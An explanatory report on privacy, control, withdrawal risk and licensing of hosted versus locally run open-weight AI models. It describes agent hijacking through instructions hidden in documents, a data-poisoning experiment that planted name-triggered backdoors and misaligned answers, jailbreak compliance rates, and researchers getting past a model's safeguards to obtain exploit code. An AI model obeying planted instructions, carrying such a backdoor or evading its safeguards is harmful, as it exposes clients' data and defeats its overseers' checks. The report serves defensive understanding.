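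In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending its users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In early November the court had not yet ruled on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

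Outsiders might also see hosted chats without going through a court. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. No court has found this to be true. In August 2026, OpenAI argued in its defense against a privacy suit that its policy expressly tells users it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

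### Other hosts, office servers and laptops

A company that hosts open-weight models can receive the same kind of order. The lawyer can at least pick a host in a suitable country that promises by contract to store nothing, and can switch if the terms get worse. But a request may pass through more companies than the customer realizes. A routing service such as OpenRouter handles the text before the host does, and the host may rent its chips from another company.

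If the firm uses its own server, an opponent who wants the file has to ask the firm. The firm knows about the demand and can object before handing anything over, whereas ChatGPT's users depended on OpenAI to object for them. The firm also decides how long to keep its logs, until it has a legal duty to preserve evidence. Its administrators can still read what the server stores, so a firm that separates two teams of lawyers because their clients' interests conflict must also separate their prompts.

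Running a model on an offline laptop also removes the risk of administrators seeing the chats. The main remaining risk is the chat history, which many programs save to disk and a backup service may copy to the internet the next time the laptop connects. Disk encryption protects the history if someone steals the laptop, but not if malware is already running on it.

A criminal case in New York shows how far this protection goes. In November 2025, FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. They seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude about his defense. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of evidence, did not cover the documents. Claude is not a lawyer,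 Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties.

Running a model on his own laptop would have removed only the objection about confidentiality in Heppner's case. The model still wouldn't have been a lawyer, and he would still have been acting on his own. The agents also found the documents in his home, where agents with a search warrant can seize a local copy as easily as a printout.

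A lawyer's own use of a model is different from a client's. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent if counsel had directed Heppner to use it. The law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the view that using AI on a legal matter automatically gives up privilege. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* says that using business services with stronger confidentiality terms would not count as disclosure to a third party under the ruling. Gil's *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that a Texas court has since protected someone's consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

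Some courts restrict AI tools directly. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes a ruling that barred "open-loop" tools for all the evidence the parties exchanged in one case. Open-loop tools are roughly those whose providers may keep what users enter. A model on the firm's own server should satisfy such a rule more easily than a hosted one, since no provider receives the evidence.

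### What control over the weights adds

A hosted service returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Someone who runs the model locally can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes in each layer. For example, a researcher might average the activations for many polite answers and for many rude ones, then add the difference between the two averages while the model writes to see whether its tone changes. Tse and colleagues note that outside auditors can use the same access to check a developer's claims, and can attack a model with the tools real attackers would use.

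A law firm is more likely to want fine-tuning. It could train a model on its past contracts without sending them to anybody. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is a small number. Training then adjusts *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 with *r* = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The firm can store the result as a small separate file, called an adapter, and switch it on or off.

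However, the adapter can leak its training data, because fine-tuned models sometimes memorize passages that a well-chosen prompt can extract. The firm should therefore guard the adapter as carefully as the contracts, and should not train one adapter on the files of clients who must not see each other's business. Fine-tuning can also accidentally damage the model's safety training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which common, harmless datasets had this effect, so the firm has to test its model again after each round of fine-tuning.

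The user also decides how the model behaves. A criminal lawyer's files may describe violence or drug dealing in detail, and a hosted service's filters may block them. With a local model, the lawyer writes the standing instructions, chooses any filters and can keep the same version throughout a case. Developers can also change tendencies that the original company trained into a model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. A model that developers had made from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

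### How text still gets out

A local model often uses tools that are not local. If the lawyer's assistant can search the web, it may send the client's name and the accusation to the search company in a query. Document search can also leak the client's file if it relies on a hosted service to index it. The lawyer may also have picked one of Ollama's hosted models by mistake. The simplest check is to disconnect the computer from the internet and see whether everything still works.

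An attacker can also make an agent with tools send data out. In agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. An opponent could hide instructions in a document that make the lawyer's agent email the client's file to somebody. Running the model locally doesn't protect against this unless the lawyer also restricts what the agent can send.

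Some owners expose the server itself by mistake. Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to every network the computer is on, including the internet if no firewall blocks it. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with another security company, found 175,108 Ollama servers exposed to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

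That total overstates how many servers were open at any one time. In the scans, 36% of the servers appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Home internet addresses also change, so the scans may have counted some machines more than once. Still, about 5,000 servers were reachable 87% of the time on average. Of all the servers, 48% listed tool calling as a capability.

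An open Ollama server doesn't automatically reveal its owner's past conversations, because the chat program usually stores those elsewhere. But strangers can run their own requests at the owner's expense, and can delete or replace the models. The danger is greatest when the server is connected to a store of documents. SentinelOne points out that an attacker can then ask the model to summarize the documents without breaking into the file system. A law firm that wants to reach its server from outside the office should put it behind a login and a private network connection.

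### What can come in with a download

Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them. Many older ones use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data, and those instructions may run as soon as the file is opened. An attacker can post such a file under a name similar to a popular model's and take over the computers of people who load it. The newer safetensors format prevents this attack by storing only numbers and a description of their layout. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, also holds only data, but bugs in the software that reads a file can still let a malicious one run code. Some models also come with their own Python code, which loading software usually runs only with the user's permission. Using only safetensors or GGUF files from the original developer, and refusing extra code, avoids most of the risk.

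A safe file can still contain a model with hidden behavior. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt includes a particular trigger, such as a name, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Nobody can yet read through billions of weights and list everything a model will do. Checking the training data may not reveal the problem either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that data which looks harmless in a test can create a backdoor once someone mixes it with clean data.

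In their simplest experiment, the researchers told a copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users or for nobody in particular. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, but never otherwise.

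Clarke and colleagues suggest that because the name and the task always appear together in the first set, training can link the German influence to either, and it tends to link it to the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without that influence, so only the name could account for it. The effect also occurred with more worrying behavior. In one test, a model gave misaligned answers under a special instruction 15.7% of the time after training on a mixture, compared with 6.7% after training on the suspect data alone. Its behavior under a normal instruction didn't change.

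These were deliberate experiments on small models, and they don't show that any released model has a backdoor. The clean data also had to resemble the suspect data closely, since unrelated examples did not produce the effect. But a firm that tests purchased training examples alone could approve a set that becomes harmful when the firm adds similar examples. Users of hosted models also face the risk of backdoors, and they can't examine the weights. An offline laptop limits the damage, because a model with a backdoor might write a misleading summary of a file but couldn't send the file to anyone.

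Political slant is easier to test for, because it shows up in answers to ordinary questions. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, on questions that Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes as politically sensitive. The slant can depend on the language, so testing a model only in English can miss most of it. CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, also published by NIST, found heavy censorship in Chinese, at rates similar to those of DeepSeek's R1-0528, but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic.

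CAISI also found that when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The newest of these evaluations, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), rates that model's security as mixed but finds the model potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

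CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so it would help to have similar tests from elsewhere. A ratio such as "four times as many" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rate. The hijacking results matter more to the lawyer than those on political slant, since few client files touch on Chinese politics but an agent may read hundreds of documents from the opposing side. The results differ enough between models that a model's Chinese origin is a poor guide to its security.

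### Sealed hardware

Some hosted services try to keep their own operators from reading prompts. Apple announced the best-known one, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024, for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Its servers run a reduced operating system with no general way for staff to log in, and are designed to delete each request after answering it.

The user's device checks the server before it sends anything. The server's security chip signs a statement identifying the software the server is running, and the device compares this with a public log of the versions Apple has released. If they match, the device encrypts the request with a key that only servers running that software can use. An outside company relays the request, so Apple doesn't learn the user's internet address. Apple also publishes the software so that independent researchers can check it for flaws or code that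 stores data.

This gives stronger protection than a promise not to keep logs. A court could order Apple to hand over stored prompts, but there would be none if the system works as designed. An order to start keeping them, like the one OpenAI received in May 2025, would require Apple to change the software. Devices would not use the new version until Apple added it to the public log, where researchers could notice the change.

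The user still has to trust Apple's chips, how Apple makes them and protects their keys, and the researchers who inspect the software. Other companies offer similar protection on ordinary data-center hardware. But in October 2025, university researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors, then forge the signed statements that users rely on. The attack requires physical access to the server, so users again have to trust the hosting company and its staff.

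People who run a model locally don't have to trust a remote operator, but they do have to trust the laptop, its operating system, the program that runs the model, the downloaded files and their own care. They can confirm that no data is leaving the laptop by switching off the network. But few people maintain a computer as well as Apple maintains its servers, so someone who rarely installs updates may be safer sending a sensitive prompt to a sealed service.

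However, Apple chooses the model, and users of Private Cloud Compute can't inspect its weights or fine-tune it. A firm that wants both privacy and control over a model too large for its own machines can rent sealed hardware and load open-weight files onto it. The firm can then choose the model, stay on the same version and add its own adapter, while the hardware makes it much harder for the provider to read the client's file.

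## What happens to users when a hosted model is withdrawn

Someone who uses a hosted model can lose it, or find it changed, for reasons they have no say in.

Providers most often withdraw old models to free chips for newer ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. It brought the model back for paying subscribers after an outcry, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Companies that use a model through an API usually get months of notice, but they still have to adapt their prompts to a successor that may answer differently.

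A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with hidden limits on its use for AI research, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model or the limits had caused it. Anthropic apologized within two days and promised to make the limits visible, but kept them in place, according to The Next Web (2026).

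Prices and terms change too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) told subscribers that after July 7 they would need usage credits for a model their plans had included until then. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price cut for that version, to $40 per million output tokens from $50 for the previous one.

Sometimes a provider runs out of computing capacity, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. The company paused new consumer subscriptions on July 19, 2026, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026), but existing subscribers kept their service (TechNode, 2026). People who were turned away couldn't yet run the model themselves, because Moonshot had promised the weights for July 27 (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

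Providers also block whole regions. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China in July 2024. Two years later, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in mainland China or Hong Kong.

Finally, a government can order customers to stop using a model or order the provider to stop offering it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. That order applied only to federal agencies, but four months later an order to Anthropic itself cut off customers worldwide.

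### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that block most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person", roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to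 comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. The dispute centered on a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It repeated the exploit task with eight other models and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, whose coding version anyone can download. Anthropic had an interest in that result,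 but if it is right, the order did almost nothing to limit attackers.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organizations. He withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but, as Anthropic admits, also flags harmless coding requests more often. Customers who had tested the model in its first three days had to test it again.

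### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which under US export law lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a license. Normally, exporters determine this themselves by checking their products against published rules. The new requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the letters don't need the formal sign-off from other departments that license applications do, S&P Global (2026) reported.

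The letter cited two legal bases, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The other, a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, is an odd basis for a rule that covers all foreigners.

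It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law does not already cover it.

The government could reply that foreign customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it.

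A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order. The government did not give up its claim to this power when it withdrew the order. Kessler said in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before releasing a model. Later that month, House members proposed a law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

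### Who lost access, and to what

Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for more than 18 days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Institutions in about 15 countries had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and their security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. More than 100 senior American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

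It is less clear what the European Union lost, because sources differ on whether it already had access. Uppsala University (2026) writes that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO received access on June 2. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer that followed weeks of negotiation. On July 1, a European Commission spokesperson was still talking about discussions to gain access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), so the EU may have lost only a promise of access.

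The damage could have been much worse. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built much on it. All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, as did its competitors' models. Optimizely, a software company that passes its customers' requests to various models, told customers whose applications specified Fable 5 to switch to Opus 4.8 or an older Claude model and leave the rest of the request unchanged. Customers abroad would find it much harder to cope with an order against all of Anthropic's models, or all American ones.

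### How developers and governments responded

Z.AI took advantage of the withdrawal by opening GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on June 13 at 5:21 p.m., matching the time of Lutnick's letter, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026). It published the weights three days later under the permissive MIT license, as Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Z.AI promised "no regional limits" in the model's description. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls.

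*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents all three announcements as responses to the order. The order could plausibly explain their timing and advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes so long to train that work on it probably began before the order.

Some customers appear to have changed their plans. Developers told The Information that they felt let down after building on Fable 5, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase was trying GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, partly to save money. Usage figures are poor evidence of a switch, because Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order.

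European politicians mostly called for European models and data centers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission had already proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the act would grade cloud and AI services on four levels of sovereignty so that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public work. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard, according to Nolan.

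Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defenses. A second American supplier would help if the US government acted against Anthropic alone, but less if the policy covered other American suppliers too. Within two weeks, OpenAI was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### Why downloaded weights keep working

Anthropic could obey the order in an evening because every request to Fable 5 went through a service it could switch off. Downloaded weights have no such checkpoint, so an order to take down the developer's download page would do nothing to a copy on a hospital's server. (Whether export law can reach weights that are already public is a separate question.)

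A user who has downloaded a model's weights keeps the files but can still lose access to rented computers. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting in France would not prevent a cut-off of American services. It gives two earlier examples: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. A company running Qwen on an American cloud could lose its servers in the same way, but it could load the same weights somewhere else, which Fable 5's customers could not do.

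### What a working fallback needs

An organization should download the weights before it needs them and keep copies in at least two places. It can check each file by computing a hash, a short string that changes if any bit of the file changes, and comparing it with the hash the developer published. This detects damage and tampering, but not a backdoor that was in the model from the start. The organization should also save the license, the settings and the program that runs the model.

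Storing a strong model costs little compared with the hardware needed to run it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 TB as published. Kimi K2.7-Code is about 595 GB and needs a server with several data-center chips. North Mini Code, from the Canadian company Cohere, has 30 billion parameters and runs on one such chip, but it is much less capable. After a large cut-off, many organizations would be looking for the same chips at once, so it's risky to wait until then to buy or rent them.

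Connecting a replacement model is often as easy as changing an address, and The New Stack says the same is true of coding agents such as Claude Code. It is harder to know whether the replacement will do the job, because it may need different instructions or make different mistakes with the same tools. The organization should keep a set of real past tasks with acceptable answers and test the replacement on them after every change. It should also send the replacement some live work every month, since staff may otherwise discover a broken connection only when they need it.

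An organization that runs its own model needs people to maintain it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that the leading providers' advantage increasingly lies in what surrounds the weights, such as deployment, safety tools and legal compliance. It reports fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each European vacancy for advanced AI engineers. That figure refers to people who can develop cutting-edge models. Keeping a server running takes more common skills, but a small organization may have nobody with those either.

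### Moving a day's work to a local model

Suppose an insurance company with 400 office staff uses Fable 5 for two kinds of work and loses access overnight. The workload is invented, but the models' sizes and scores are real.

| Work | Jobs per day | Output tokens per job | Output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, data extraction, routine letters | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 million |
| Memos, spreadsheets, presentations | 400 | 25,000 | 10 million |

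The company has prepared GLM-5.2 as its fallback. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model takes up about 424 GB. It fits on a server with eight 80 GB chips, leaving about 216 GB for the key-value cache and software. If the server generated 1,000 tokens a second across all users in the company's tests, it could produce 28.8 million tokens in an eight-hour day, well above the 18 million needed.

But the work doesn't arrive evenly. If a quarter of it comes in the busiest hour, staff need 4.5 million tokens in that hour, but the server can produce only 3.6 million. If short jobs go first, 36 of that hour's 100 documents have to wait, and processing them takes another 15 minutes at the server's full capacity. That delay is tolerable, but a broken server would be much worse, because all the work would stop unless the company had a second server or a contract with a host.

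The loss in quality falls mainly on the documents. AA-Briefcase, a test of how well agents produce business documents, rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives 1,587 points for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. On the usual Elo scale, a model that trails another by *d* points should win this share of direct comparisons:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

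GLM-5.2 trails Fable 5 by 321 points, so it should win about 14% of head-to-head comparisons. Of the day's 400 documents, Fable 5 would have done better on about 346. Most of the weaker versions may still be usable, but if each takes five more minutes to correct, the staff spend 29 extra hours a day, or the working time of nearly four people. GLM-5.2's rating is for its maximum reasoning effort, which uses more tokens, and a 4-bit copy may do slightly worse.

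Withdrawal should affect the short jobs much less. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that businesses can use cheaper models for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. In this example, short jobs make up 95% of the requests but only 44% of the tokens, and probably an even smaller share of the work that is hard to get right.

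In June 2026, the insurer's best first move would have been to switch to Opus 4.8, which should win 21% of comparisons with Fable 5 and needs no new hardware. Its next option would have been an open-weight model run by a host in another country. At the prices Gordon gives, the day's output would cost $900 with Fable 5 and about $63 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A server like the one above costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the insurer might buy a smaller machine and reserve it for work that can't be interrupted or must stay on site.

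### Large providers in a crisis

Keeping everything in-house or in-country also has risks. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, published in April 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that large American cloud companies can often keep a service running through a crisis that would stop a domestic one, because they can move work between countries. In March 2021, a fire at a Strasbourg data center run by the French company OVH destroyed the data of thousands of customers, and some of the infrastructure had no backup elsewhere. More recently, Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates took down two of Amazon's three data centers in the region and disrupted banks and payments. Amazon could normally have moved the work abroad, but the UAE's rules on keeping data in the country limited this.

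CNAS is right about fires and missiles, and a single server in an insurer's basement is more exposed to both than Amazon is. But spare data centers did not help two months later, when Lutnick's order disabled Fable 5 in every country at once. An organization worried about both physical damage and government orders can keep copies of open weights in two countries, with hosts that answer to different governments. CNAS itself recommends that the United States offer open-weight models to countries that want more control.

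The strongest open-weight models in June were Chinese, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The new dependence is milder in one way, because Beijing can't switch off a copy that a European hospital already holds. But the hospital would still rely on Chinese companies for corrections and better versions. China has also drafted export controls that could affect future open-weight releases. The Centre estimates that Mistral, the main European alternative, was 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese models. Mistral also cost more per token.

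How much a withdrawal matters depends on the work. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford paper based partly on a workshop held five days after the order, urges governments to separate uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models. A hospital that summarizes patient letters can plan to fall back on an older open-weight model from any country, but a national cybersecurity agency that lost Mythos 5 in June had no equally capable model to download.

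## What model licenses allow and whether they can be enforced

A hospital that keeps a copy of a model's files still needs the right to use them. The developer grants that right in a license, which states who may copy, change and sell the model, and on what conditions. Software licenses work because copyright lets owners forbid copying, and therefore set conditions for allowing it. It is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights, but developers write their licenses as if it did.

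### The main kinds of license

The MIT license lets anyone use, change and sell the work, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the license text. Apache 2.0 is similar but adds a patent license and requires people who change files to mark them as changed. These duties apply only when someone distributes copies, so a company that runs an MIT-licensed model on its own servers and sells the answers doesn't have to tell customers whose model it is.

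Moonshot AI based its license for Kimi K3 on the MIT text and added conditions for large companies. The biggest products must display the model's name, and most companies that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement.

Meta wrote its own license for Llama. The agreement in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) gives no rights to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released, unless Meta chooses to grant them. Companies that passed that number later are unaffected. Anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their copyright loses the license on the day they file, so a newspaper that uses Llama would have to stop before bringing such a suit against Meta.

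MiniMax published M2.7 for noncommercial use only. Responsible AI licenses (RAIL) allow commercial use but ban a list of harmful or sensitive uses, and anyone who passes on a derivative must apply the same bans to it. The best-known example is CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022.

| License | Commercial use | Attribution | Banned uses | Derivatives | Termination |
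|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Notice and license text in copies | None | Any terms, if the notice stays | No clause |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Notices and license text in copies; changed files marked | None | Any terms for the changes | Patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit over the work |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, but hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue need an agreement | Notice in copies; "Kimi K3" on the screen of very large products | Illegal uses | Allowed, on the same conditions | No clause |
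| Llama 4 | Yes, below the 700 million user cap | Notice in copies; "Built with Llama"; "Llama" at the start of a derivative's name | A separate use policy | Allowed, with a copy of the agreement | Meta can end it for any breach, and the user must delete the model |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Only with written permission | Notice in copies; "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on commercial products | Military use, disinformation, discrimination and others | Allowed for noncommercial use | No clause |
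| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Yes | Notices and license text in copies; changed files marked | Medical advice, predicting crimes and others | Any terms that include the bans | Patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit; the developer may restrict use that breaks the terms |

Suppose the insurer that lost Fable 5 wants an open-weight model to write letters to its customers. It could use an MIT-licensed model such as GLM-5.2 without asking permission, but it would need permission to use M2.7 because the letters are part of its business.

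An insurer that uses Kimi K3 to write letters needs no agreement with Moonshot, since it doesn't sell access to a model, but the license's display rule could apply. The rule covers commercial services with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Internal use is exempt only if the model's outputs stay inside the company, and the insurer sends these letters out. On a literal reading, a large insurer would have to put "Kimi K3" on its customer website. Moonshot probably didn't have insurance letters in mind, but a careful lawyer would check whether the rule covers them.

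Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not grant people or companies based in the European Union the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so a French insurer, for example, could not use any of them. MiniMax excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the license for its video model H3. It attributes the American exclusion to a lawsuit by Hollywood studios and the others to unsettled regulation, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

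Noncommercial terms are hard to apply in borderline cases. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *license*, a user asked whether writing a commercial application with M2.7's help requires permission. The license text in AboutCode's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026) supports either answer. It allows people to run the model themselves for coding and developing applications, but only for personal purposes, and it forbids any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage" without authorization.

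### New terms for hosts

The strictest new conditions of 2026 target companies that host models for others. Kimi K3's rule applies to any company that gives third parties real control over a model's inputs, settings or training data, typically through an API. It doesn't apply to applications that use the model only within particular features, or to services that only pass requests to another host.

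The $20 million threshold counts the revenue of the company and its affiliates from all sources. 虎嗅网 notes that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from hosting models needs no agreement, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one before it serves any Kimi customers. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. That seems right for international platforms. In China, however, the largest independent host, SiliconFlow, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, so the rule mainly affects the big cloud companies there.

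Other developers set different terms. MiniMax relaxed its terms with M3, two months after M2.7. The M3 license requires only a label and a one-time notice to MiniMax for products that earn up to $20 million a year. Z.AI dropped the MIT license when it released GLM-5.3. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes a clause that requires hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use. It also notes that the license doesn't define "affiliates", whereas the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines.

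Alibaba used three licenses for one generation of Qwen. The 27-billion-parameter model is under Apache 2.0, while the largest model has a custom license that requires hosts above a $50 million revenue threshold to get permission, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The license for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model, has no threshold, so hosts of any size need permission. The two custom licenses also cover makers of "AI work assistants", which Alibaba defines as products mainly for coding or office work, such as its own Qoder. Shopping assistants and translation tools are exempt. These restrictions protect Alibaba's own products from rivals built on its best models.

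These terms have led to negotiations but little visible income so far. 虎嗅网 cites Reuters reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of Kimi-related revenue from some partners and had begun talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed that it had a commercial agreement with Moonshot. DeepSeek chose to earn money from its own hosting instead. On August 13 it released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT license and raised the peak price of its hosted output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. Its founder had told investors that other hosts couldn't match its costs, but the higher price makes it easier for them to compete.

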